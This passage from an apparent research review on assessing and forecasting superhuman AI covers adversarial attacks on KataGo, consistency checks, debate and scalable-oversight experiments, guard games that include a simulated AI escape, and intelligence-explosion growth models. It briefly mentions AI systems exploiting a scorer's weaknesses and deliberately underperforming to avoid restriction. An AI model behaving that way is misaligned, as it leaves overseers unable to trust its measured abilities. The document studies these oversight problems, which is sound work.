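The repairs made attacks harder. According to the researchers' summary, *Beyond the Board*, one adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when that version searched 4,096 positions per move, but only 27% when it searched 65,536. None of the repairs gave KataGo a general understanding of rings, which people pick up quickly.

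A test on randomly chosen tasks would probably have missed this flaw. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it before. KataGo is therefore a close real counterpart to Burden's imaginary chess champion that loses to an amateur.

KataGo is still superhuman by any ordinary measure, and the comparison with people isn't entirely fair. Nobody can freeze a human champion and play millions of practice games against the copy, so human champions may also have blind spots that nobody has found. But they would presumably stop falling for the same trick after a few losses.

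A weak player exposed a serious error in a much stronger one, which is encouraging for testers. The adversary needed many attempts, and it needed a clear signal of success, which the rules of Go supplied. Searching this way for errors in a system that gives economic advice would be harder, because the search program would need some way to tell when the advice was bad.

### Checking answers against each other

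Testers can sometimes catch an error without knowing the right answer. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because no team can win without doing so. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. The tester picks inputs *x* with a known relation *P* and works out a relation *Q* that the true answers *y* must satisfy:

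*P*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …) ⇒ *Q*(*y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>, …)

If the system's answers break *Q*, at least one of them is wrong, though the tester can't tell which.

Researchers tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program that rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or reflecting a position without pawns or castling doesn't change its true value, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In each of those 180, at least one of the two ratings must have been wrong by more than 0.25, because no true value could be within 0.25 of both. A tester can therefore establish a minimum size for an error without knowing the correct rating.

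Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Searching for troublesome positions found up to nine times more failures than picking positions at random.

The method also works where people disagree about the right answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early chatbot model, to make bail decisions, and it was sometimes more likely to release a suspect who had committed more crimes. People can recognize this as an error even if they disagree about who should get bail.

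Consistent answers may still be wrong. A program that rated every chess position 0 would pass all the checks on Leela without being able to tell a winning position from a losing one. Contradictions are therefore useful evidence against a claim of superintelligence, especially if they are frequent and serious, but their absence is only weak evidence for it.

### Judging confidence without true answers

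Another AI system could judge answers in place of an answer key. *The Verification Tax* (Jason Wang, 2026) proves a limit on using such judges to measure calibration. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Its calibration error is the average gap between its confidence and its success rate.

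The proof compares two possible worlds in which a system answers 1,000 questions, each with 90% confidence. In one world, 900 of the answers are right, so the system's calibration error is zero. In the other, only 500 are right, so the error is 40 percentage points. If the judge sees the same questions, answers and confidence levels in both worlds, it has to give the same estimate of the error in both. An estimate of 20 points is off by 20 in each world, and any other estimate is off by more than 20 in one of them.

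Wang's general result concerns the worst case over all the ways in which the gap might vary with confidence:

worst expected error ≥ min(*L*, 1)/2

*L* limits how quickly the gap can change as confidence rises. If *L* is at least 1, the bound is 50 percentage points, however many answers the judge reads. That figure is slightly too high for most systems. A system that always claims 90% confidence can't be overconfident by more than 90 points, so the two-worlds argument establishes only that the worst-case error is at least 45 points.

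The theorem covers only worst-case calibration error, and it applies only when the judge has no true answers to compare against. Wang states that it holds regardless of the judge's ability, but the proof requires that the same answers to the same questions could be right in one world and wrong in the other. This can't happen with 83 × 97 = 8,051, which a judge can check. The result therefore matters most for questions the judge can't settle by its own reasoning, which is the usual situation for a weak judge assessing an ASI.

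Knowing the true answers removes this obstacle, but a tester needs more of them to assess a better system. Wang shows that if a system is wrong on a fraction *ε* of questions, a tester needs on the order of 1/*ε* true answers to detect a calibration error as large as *ε*. For a system that errs once in 10,000 answers, that means roughly 10,000 questions with known answers.

### Non-experts with a better-informed assistant

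Scalable oversight means supervising a system that may be more capable than its supervisors. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study it called sandwiching. Experimenters choose a task on which an AI system is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the system without expert help, and the experts then mark the results.

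Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version with an existing answer key in place of the experts. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions, or 100 questions about short stories that they had only five minutes to read. They could discuss the questions with a chatbot that often made mistakes. With its help they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided.

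Each task had only five participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each for doing better than the chatbot without any help. The exclusions make sense because the design needs people who are worse than the system, but they mean the results come from eight people.

Later experiments with more accurate systems were less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which human judges given extra assistance did no better overall than those who simply talked to the model. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) combined the verdicts of an AI fact-checker with those of human raters, depending on how confident the AI was. The combination was 90.4% accurate, which was better than the AI alone, but also giving the raters AI assistance raised accuracy only to 90.7%. To improve on a system that is usually right, people have to recognise its few mistakes, and they often fail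 to do so.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. The judge might miss a flaw in an argument, but the opposing system has an incentive to point it out. The proposal depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with people in all the roles, most of them from a university debating team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story and the judge hadn't. One debater argued for the right answer to a question about the story and the other for a wrong one, and both could show the judge short quotations from it. The judge decided when to stop and lost a little of their score for every extra round.

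For comparison, some judges questioned a single consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultations, and the debates were about a third shorter. Michael and colleagues traced 46% of the errors in debates to honest debaters who missed a good argument, a mistake that more skilful debaters should make less often. In the consultations, 52% of the errors arose because the consultant obscured the evidence, which a more skilful consultant would presumably do better. When GPT-4 took over as debater and consultant, debate had no advantage.

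The judges in this experiment lacked information rather than ability, since any of them could have answered the questions after reading the story. An ASI's judges might have all the relevant information and still not understand it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) came closer to that situation. Its judges were weaker AI models that could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. One strong model answered a programming or logic problem and defended its answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. The table shows the gain over a version with no critic, measured in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

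| Stronger model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% and 65.2% | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4, within chance |
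| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2, within chance |

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge also checked its objections. In the two pairs with no gain, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Still, the critic helped in the two pairs with the widest gaps in problem-solving, so a larger gap doesn't always make assessment worse, because it can also give the judge a better critic.

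In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, and each person judged one debate. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, while talking to a single consultant made no significant difference.

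Debate helped, but accuracy was only 57.6%, which is a poor basis for assessment when tossing a coin would give 50%. Combining several people's weighted votes raised accuracy to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

### How success changes as the gap grows

Weaker judges seem to benefit from different methods than stronger ones. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the accuracy of the weakest judge by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that letting the first debater reply to its critic helped when the researchers had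 weakened the judge, but not with their standard judge. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that replies made no measurable difference. The method that works best for today's judges may therefore not be the best one when the gap between judge and system is much wider.

Engels and colleagues measured the effect of the gap more directly. They had AI models of different strengths play four games in which a guard tries to catch or resist an opponent. Depending on the game, the guard judges a debate, looks for a hidden flaw in a computer program, tries to identify the one secret enemy in a group, or tries to keep a simulated AI from escaping. They gave each model separate Elo ratings as guard and opponent, then compared these with ratings of its general ability, which were based on people's votes for the better of two chatbot answers.

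In debate, the judges improved with general ability but the debaters hardly did, which is good news for weak judges. In the game with hidden flaws, however, general ability helped the attacker more than the guard, mainly because stronger models more often produced a flaw that worked.

Engels and colleagues then asked whether a chain of systems, each supervising a slightly stronger one, could bridge a large gap in ability. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose that a guard has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and that each point of general ability adds one point to the rating in the game. If the guard has to supervise a system 400 points stronger in one step, the gap cancels its advantage and it succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, it succeeds 76% of the time at each and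 58% overall. With four steps of 100 points, it succeeds 85% of the time at each but only 52% overall, because there are more chances to fail.

Engels and colleagues used their measured ratings to calculate the success rate of the best chain for a general gap of 400 points. It was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for finding the secret enemy, 10.0% for hidden flaws and 9.4% for the simulated escape. The rates were lower for stronger systems. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact figures are out of date, and the games are crude versions of real supervision. But a method that fails about half the time in its best case is far from reliable enough to assess an ASI.

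### Judges who make mistakes

A checker can use coin tosses to test a powerful system in an interactive proof, but the proof assumes that the checker follows the procedure correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for human checkers who make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person does the check incorrectly.

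For example, suppose a check done correctly still misses a false claim half the time, and people make a mistake in 10% of checks. A false claim then has at most a 60% chance of passing one check. If the checks are independent, its chance of passing ten is at most 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. But if the system has found an argument that misleads the same person in the same way every time, repeating the check helps little.

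Such an argument need not contain a false statement. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the way truthful evidence is framed can affect how people interpret it. Carro and colleagues found a related problem when several similar AI judges discussed a case. A judge who alone had the right answer was more likely to give it up than a judge who alone had a wrong answer was to correct it. The pattern reversed when the group of judges was more varied.

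A system under test may also exploit weaknesses in its scorer, so a high score from a fallible judge may overstate the system's ability. Yang and colleagues note that such exploitation becomes more likely as scores depend less on independent evidence, such as whether a program runs. A system might instead underperform on purpose, for instance if a high score would lead people to restrict it, so a low score may understate its ability.

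### From small gaps to ASI

Testers don't need a judge who is right every time to measure how good a system is on average. Suppose the judge approves a fraction *a* of the system's right answers and a fraction *b* of its wrong ones. If the judge approves a fraction *r* of all the answers, the share that are really right is

*t* = (*r* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

If the judge approves 84% of right answers (*a*) and 16% of wrong ones (*b*), an overall approval rate of 80% implies that the system is right about 94% of the time. This estimate is useful as long as *a* and *b* are accurate. If the system's wrong answers were so persuasive that the judge approved 80% of them, the same overall approval rate could mean that every answer was wrong.

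Researchers can measure *b* only where they know the truth, which so far means on systems much weaker than an ASI. The gaps between judges and systems in the experiments are also small compared with the gap between human judges and an ASI. The judges either had not read a story that the debaters had read, or were members of the public listening to Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody knows how many Elo points would correspond to Genewein and colleagues' main bar for ASI. The present results don't justify a forecast of how persuasive an ASI's mistakes would be.

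Some methods work however large the gap between tester and system, because the tester's job gets no harder as the system gets stronger. A tester with a tablebase could identify a bad move by an ASI as easily as one by a beginner, and a contradiction is an error no matter who makes it. Debate has this property only if a judge can follow the decisive step of an argument about something far beyond their understanding, and so far nobody has shown that judges generally can.

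Chess would allow a test with a much wider gap between judge and debaters. A beginner could judge debates between two superhuman programs about who is winning a seven-piece position, and a tablebase would give the correct answer. Researchers could then replace the programs with stronger ones and see whether the beginner's accuracy held up. A good result would apply most directly to questions like those in chess, where a debater can support a claim with specific moves that the judge can play through.

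## Projections from trends and growth models

Most projections of ASI rely on some or all of four premises:

- Developers' computing power keeps growing.
- More computing power makes AI systems more capable.
- AI systems take over AI research.
- The returns to that research don't fall too fast.

A projection of steady progress depends only on growing compute and a reliable link between compute and capability. A projection of an intelligence explosion also depends on AI systems doing AI research and getting good returns from it.

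### How fast effective compute grows

Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra hardware. If a new training method produces the same model with a third of the computing, that counts as tripling the developer's chips. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: about 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms.

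1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to ten and warn that the true figure could be significantly larger or smaller, because every factor is uncertain and the errors multiply. The errors also compound over time. After a decade, tenfold growth a year gives a factor of 10 billion, but fivefold gives only about 10 million. Some estimates put the gain from algorithms at sixfold a year, which would raise the ten-year factor to about 33 trillion.

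Spending on AI hardware can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long. If companies spent $500 billion this year, that growth would bring annual spending to about $122 trillion in six years, roughly what the whole world economy produces in a year today. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if this growth ended, better hardware and algorithms would still make a given AI workload at least four times cheaper each year, or about a million times cheaper after ten years. Today's systems would then cost almost nothing to run, but the lower cost wouldn't in itself make them more capable.

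The factor for algorithms is the hardest to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects estimates that range from 1.5-fold a year for training small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. The estimates differ partly because some improvements help large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once developers stopped adding hardware. If that is even partly true, the three factors aren't independent, and a slowdown in spending would also slow the gains from algorithms.

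### What more compute buys

Cunningham and colleagues compared models' training compute with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their result implies that ten times as much compute adds about 15 points, slightly more than the 12.5-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. The relationship has been fairly steady across many orders of magnitude, so the premise that more compute makes models more capable has good support, at least on benchmarks.

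Whether capability grows linearly or exponentially depends partly on the scale used to measure it. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, the index rises linearly, by a constant number of points. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in chess. Programs have gained Elo points at a roughly constant rate, but every 400-point gain multiplies their odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so those odds have grown exponentially.

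Some scales can reach infinity without a remarkable change in a system's abilities. Suppose a system's chance of working for an hour without a mistake rises from 99% to 99.9% and then to 100%. The average time between its mistakes rises from about 100 hours to 1,000 hours and then to infinity, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of work. Ord thinks METR's time horizons are somewhat like this, so a system with an infinite horizon might still lack abilities that the tasks don't test.

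### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The company has also tried to measure automation across all its research and development. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, it divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. AI systems led 26% of the work in August, up from about 1% in March, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

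The code figure leaves out all work except coding, including deciding what to build, and it counts a useless program as much as a valuable one of the same length. The 26% figure is closer to the input used in the growth models, but it comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check individual ratings or see which tasks people still do.

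Those remaining tasks limit how much faster the research can go. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, the project would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Even if AI did 90% of the work instantly, the project would go only ten times as fast, because people would still need their usual time for the last tenth.

In early 2025, METR measured AI's effect on speed directly by giving 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks and deciding at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Those AI tools are long out of date, so the trial is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. But it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

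Most of the newer evidence comes from surveys. Cunningham and colleagues cite gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers, and about four times among Anthropic staff who used Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even if it were right, it would describe only people's own tasks, and AI research also depends on computing power for experiments.

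### When growth feeds on itself

In the simplest model of an intelligence explosion, the speed of progress depends on the level AI has already reached. If *A* is that level, the model is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*p*</sup>

where *k* is a constant and *p* determines how strongly progress feeds on itself. If *p* is less than 1, *A* keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. If *p* is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and *A* grows exponentially. If *p* is greater than 1, the growth rate keeps rising and *A* reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. The equation would stop being accurate at some point before that date, but it might describe a large part of the rise well.

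It is very hard to tell early on which kind of growth is under way. The three curves below all start at 1 and at first grow equally fast. The explosive curve is 1/(1 − *t*), the exponential curve is *e*<sup>*t*</sup>, and the third curve levels off at 3.

| Time | Explosive | Exponential | Levelling off at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.111 | 1.105 | 1.102 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 1.54 |
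| 0.9 | 10.00 | 2.46 | 1.98 |

At time 0.1 the curves are within 1% of one another. No measure of AI capability is nearly that precise, and METR's correction for noise in its human timings might by itself lower the leading models' time horizons by 30%. Early data therefore can't show which curve AI is on. The explosive curve reaches infinity at time 1, and a measure accurate to within 5% could distinguish it from the others by time 0.5.

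A ceiling can stay hidden for much longer. If the last curve levelled off at 30 instead of 3, it would be 2.41 at time 0.9, only 2% below the exponential.

Researchers already disagree in this way about real data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and argues that the data support a plateau about as well as exponential growth. On this account, the underlying models had stopped improving, and the gains came from teaching them to reason step by step, which would help only temporarily. Horizons have since grown to about a working week, which counts against an early plateau but doesn't rule out a later one.

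### Whether research pays for itself

Economists have a standard model of research that helps to estimate *p*. In this model, *L* researchers improve a technology at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

where *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is usually at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. A positive *β* means that ideas get harder to find as the technology advances.

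With a fixed number of human researchers, progress in this model slows down. But suppose that AI does all the research and that *A* measures how efficiently it uses computing power. Doubling *A* then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. *L* is therefore proportional to *A*, and the speed of progress is proportional to *A*<sup>1+*λ*−*β*</sup>. Growth is explosive if *λ* is greater than *β*, or in other words if the ratio

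*r* = *λ*/*β*

is greater than 1. This ratio is called the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. At *r* = 1, each doubling of efficiency supplies just enough extra research to produce the next doubling at the same pace.

Tadepalli compares estimates from several fields:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
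| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of AI on fixed tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, one estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. The evidence therefore favors acceleration after full automation but does not establish it.

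The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from extra chips. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Some also use the number of people who publish papers in a field as a crude measure of research effort.

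Chan and colleagues work out what the higher estimates would imply. They average the results for three areas of AI research, which gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. If efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at the starting pace would take about five weeks. This assumes that AI does all the research, that the returns stay the same throughout, and that nothing else slows progress.

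A *λ* of 1.40 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while most models assume that the speed less than doubles. If *λ* is 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes only slightly longer, about 23 months instead of 17. But an *r* of 0.9, which is well within most of the ranges in the table, would rule out a lasting acceleration.

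### Many weak researchers or a few strong ones

The simple model assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than a leading researcher. Tadepalli's own model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing.

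An intelligence explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers must cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates the returns at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and 49% of the runs produced an intelligence explosion. That figure depends on the input ranges, which were chosen to cover the published evidence, and other reasonable ranges would give a different one. Tadepalli says it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model also leaves out the computing power that developers need for training and experiments.

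The runs are more useful for showing what to measure. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of runs with the fastest growth in efficiency and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24%.

The capability estimate depends on METR's time horizons and an assumption about how research work divides into short and long tasks. Under that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. Tadepalli fitted this division to 96 tasks that METR had timed people doing. METR has few human timings above eight hours, so the model has to extrapolate to the many research projects that take months.

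### Experiments and waiting time

Even a vast number of AI researchers might have to wait for computing power, because they learn which ideas work by running experiments. Whitfill and Wu studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their main model, research labour can largely replace computing power, so a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion. But if researchers have to test their ideas on models as large as the best existing ones, computing power could remain a bottleneck.

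Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive, which seems fair, since the findings cover only four companies. They also cite an estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models. The estimate doesn't show how much of the computing used for experiments a better researcher could save.

Ord points out that equations like those above treat progress as continuous, although AI improves in steps, as developers design a model, train it and use it to help build the next one. If each step takes at least some fixed time, *A* can't reach infinity in a finite time, however much each step raises it.

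Suppose *A* takes two years to double the first time, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The times are 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months, which is about how long the largest training runs last today. The doublings speed up until they come every three months and then stay at that pace. From then on *A* grows exponentially, 16-fold a year, and stays finite.

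That would still be extremely fast. Ord's argument counts against a literal infinity, but he warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous. Developers may also find ways to shorten the rounds, for instance by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such methods can go.

### An estimate of where the loop stands now

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to calculate whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. They assume that *r* is 1, so a given percentage increase in research effort eventually produces the same percentage increase in the efficiency of algorithms. They estimate that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 6.5 points have to make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly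 15% more productive per point.

The actual gain in productivity seems to be lower than 15% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's engineers are now four times as productive, the gain is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, they would be about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

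This conclusion is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1 because they assume that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms both triple every year. They also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure and changing nothing else would raise *r* to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to below 8% per point, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. But the fourfold gain in productivity is probably too high, and with a lower figure the loop might not sustain itself.

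An acceleration might also be narrow. AI systems could get rapidly better at writing efficient code, where a program can check the results, and use that skill to speed up their own development, while making much slower progress in medicine or politics. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but it wouldn't be enough for ASI.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

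In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for an intelligence explosion is much too weak. Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. For that to happen, fast growth would have to continue while intelligence multiplied many times over, so a short burst wouldn't be enough. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs many excellent reasons, not just suggestive considerations.

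World population is Thorstad's example of fast growth that didn't last. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted an explosive curve to past population figures and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the population is about 8.3 billion. The curve matched the past well, but population growth began to slow within about ten years of the prediction.

Thorstad also argues that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep computer chips improving at their usual rate grew 18-fold. Thorstad's remaining objections are that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, that hardware has physical limits, and that intelligence may grow far more slowly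 than the computing power behind it. If intelligence had doubled every two years along with chips, AI would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and it is hard to say what that would mean.

The growth models already include the effect of ideas getting harder to find, represented by *β*, and they can still produce an explosion if the number of AI researchers grows fast enough. Genewein and colleagues note that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year. The chip industry took 43 years to achieve the same increase. The comparison works better for thinking than for experiments, which still take time and computing power.

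Population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer, whereas a company can copy AI researchers for as long as it has chips to run them on. But other limits could slow AI progress, and the growth curves might not show them in advance, just as von Foerster's curve didn't show that people would choose to have fewer children.

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson replied to Thorstad and other sceptics in a paper that they announced in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They argue that people should take the singularity hypothesis more seriously, but define it as a period of rapid technological progress after AI becomes able to contribute to AI research. This claim is much weaker than the one Thorstad attacks, and someone could accept it while agreeing with him that AI won't become a thousand times more intelligent than people.

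In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that AI able to stand in for human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. This wouldn't require endless acceleration, because five years of progress at 20 times its past speed would be enough.

Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is still a good objection to the original claim. The best estimates of *r* are close to 1 and come from a short period in which people did most of the research, so they can't show that returns would stay above 1 while AI improved a thousandfold. The replies support the weaker claim better, since a temporary acceleration needs good returns only for a while. Such an acceleration may or may not be enough to produce an ASI by Google DeepMind's standard.

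### A forecast to the nearest day

A growth model can give a precise answer to a narrow question. For example, a forecaster might use one to estimate that if a leading company delayed training its next AI system by six weeks, dangerous capabilities would arrive 2 to 3 days later.

The precision of this estimate may be justified even though forecasts of the capabilities themselves differ by years, because a difference between two dates can be easier to estimate than either date. Someone who doesn't know when a train will arrive may still know that a closed platform will delay it by three minutes. A small figure could also be reasonable, because the company might continue smaller experiments during the delay and other companies might not stop at all.

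The estimate implies that only about 6% of a 42-day delay carries through to the final date, but nobody has measured that percentage. It depends on how well small experiments can replace a large training run and on which company will develop the dangerous capabilities first. The delay to the final date would be the full six weeks if everything waited for the delayed company's next system, and zero if another company was going to get there first regardless. Modelers have to make assumptions about both factors, and their estimates can't be more reliable than those assumptions.

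Nobody could check the estimate afterwards. If dangerous capabilities appeared in 2028, people still wouldn't know when they would have appeared without the delay.

### What would count for or against an explosion

Some evidence could still move a reasonable person in one direction or the other.

| What to measure | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms while computing power is constant | Gains continue or speed up | Gains fade |
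| Extra research output per point on Epoch's index | Above about 15% for several generations of models | Stays near 9% or falls |
| Research tasks that only people can do | Keep disappearing, including the choice of what to try next | The same tasks remain and take up most of the staff's time |
| Time from one generation of models to the next | Keeps falling | Stops falling at several months |
| Work that no program can check | Improves about as fast as coding and mathematics | Falls further behind |

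No single row would settle the question. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Returns may later rise above 1 or fall below it. Better estimates of *r* would also change the 15% threshold.

AI companies could collect much of this evidence now. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, to see how well one can replace the other. A cheaper version would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Tadepalli's results suggest starting with the efficiency of the best models. The companies could measure this directly, while outsiders have to infer it from the prices and scores of a few public models.

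## Expert forecasts and their record

Growth models need assumptions about how much progress research will produce, which forecasters must choose by judgment. Surveys collect such judgments from many experts. Most surveys cover machines that match or outperform human workers, and only a few cover anything much more capable.

### What AI researchers predicted

AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. In October 2023, 1,714 of them estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

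The bar in the 2047 forecast is well above the abilities of a typical person, although people often treat the year as a date for human-level AI. It is close to some of the lower definitions of ASI, but the question concerns machines in general, so a large collection of narrow superhuman systems would meet the bar even if no single system did.

Another 774 participants answered a version about when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table shows when each combined forecast reached 50%.

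| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

These answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier, but in the 2023 survey it was 69 years later. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The people who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, which may have brought particular obstacles to mind. At least one of the forecasts is probably badly wrong, but as with the consistency checks on chess programs, the contradiction doesn't show which.

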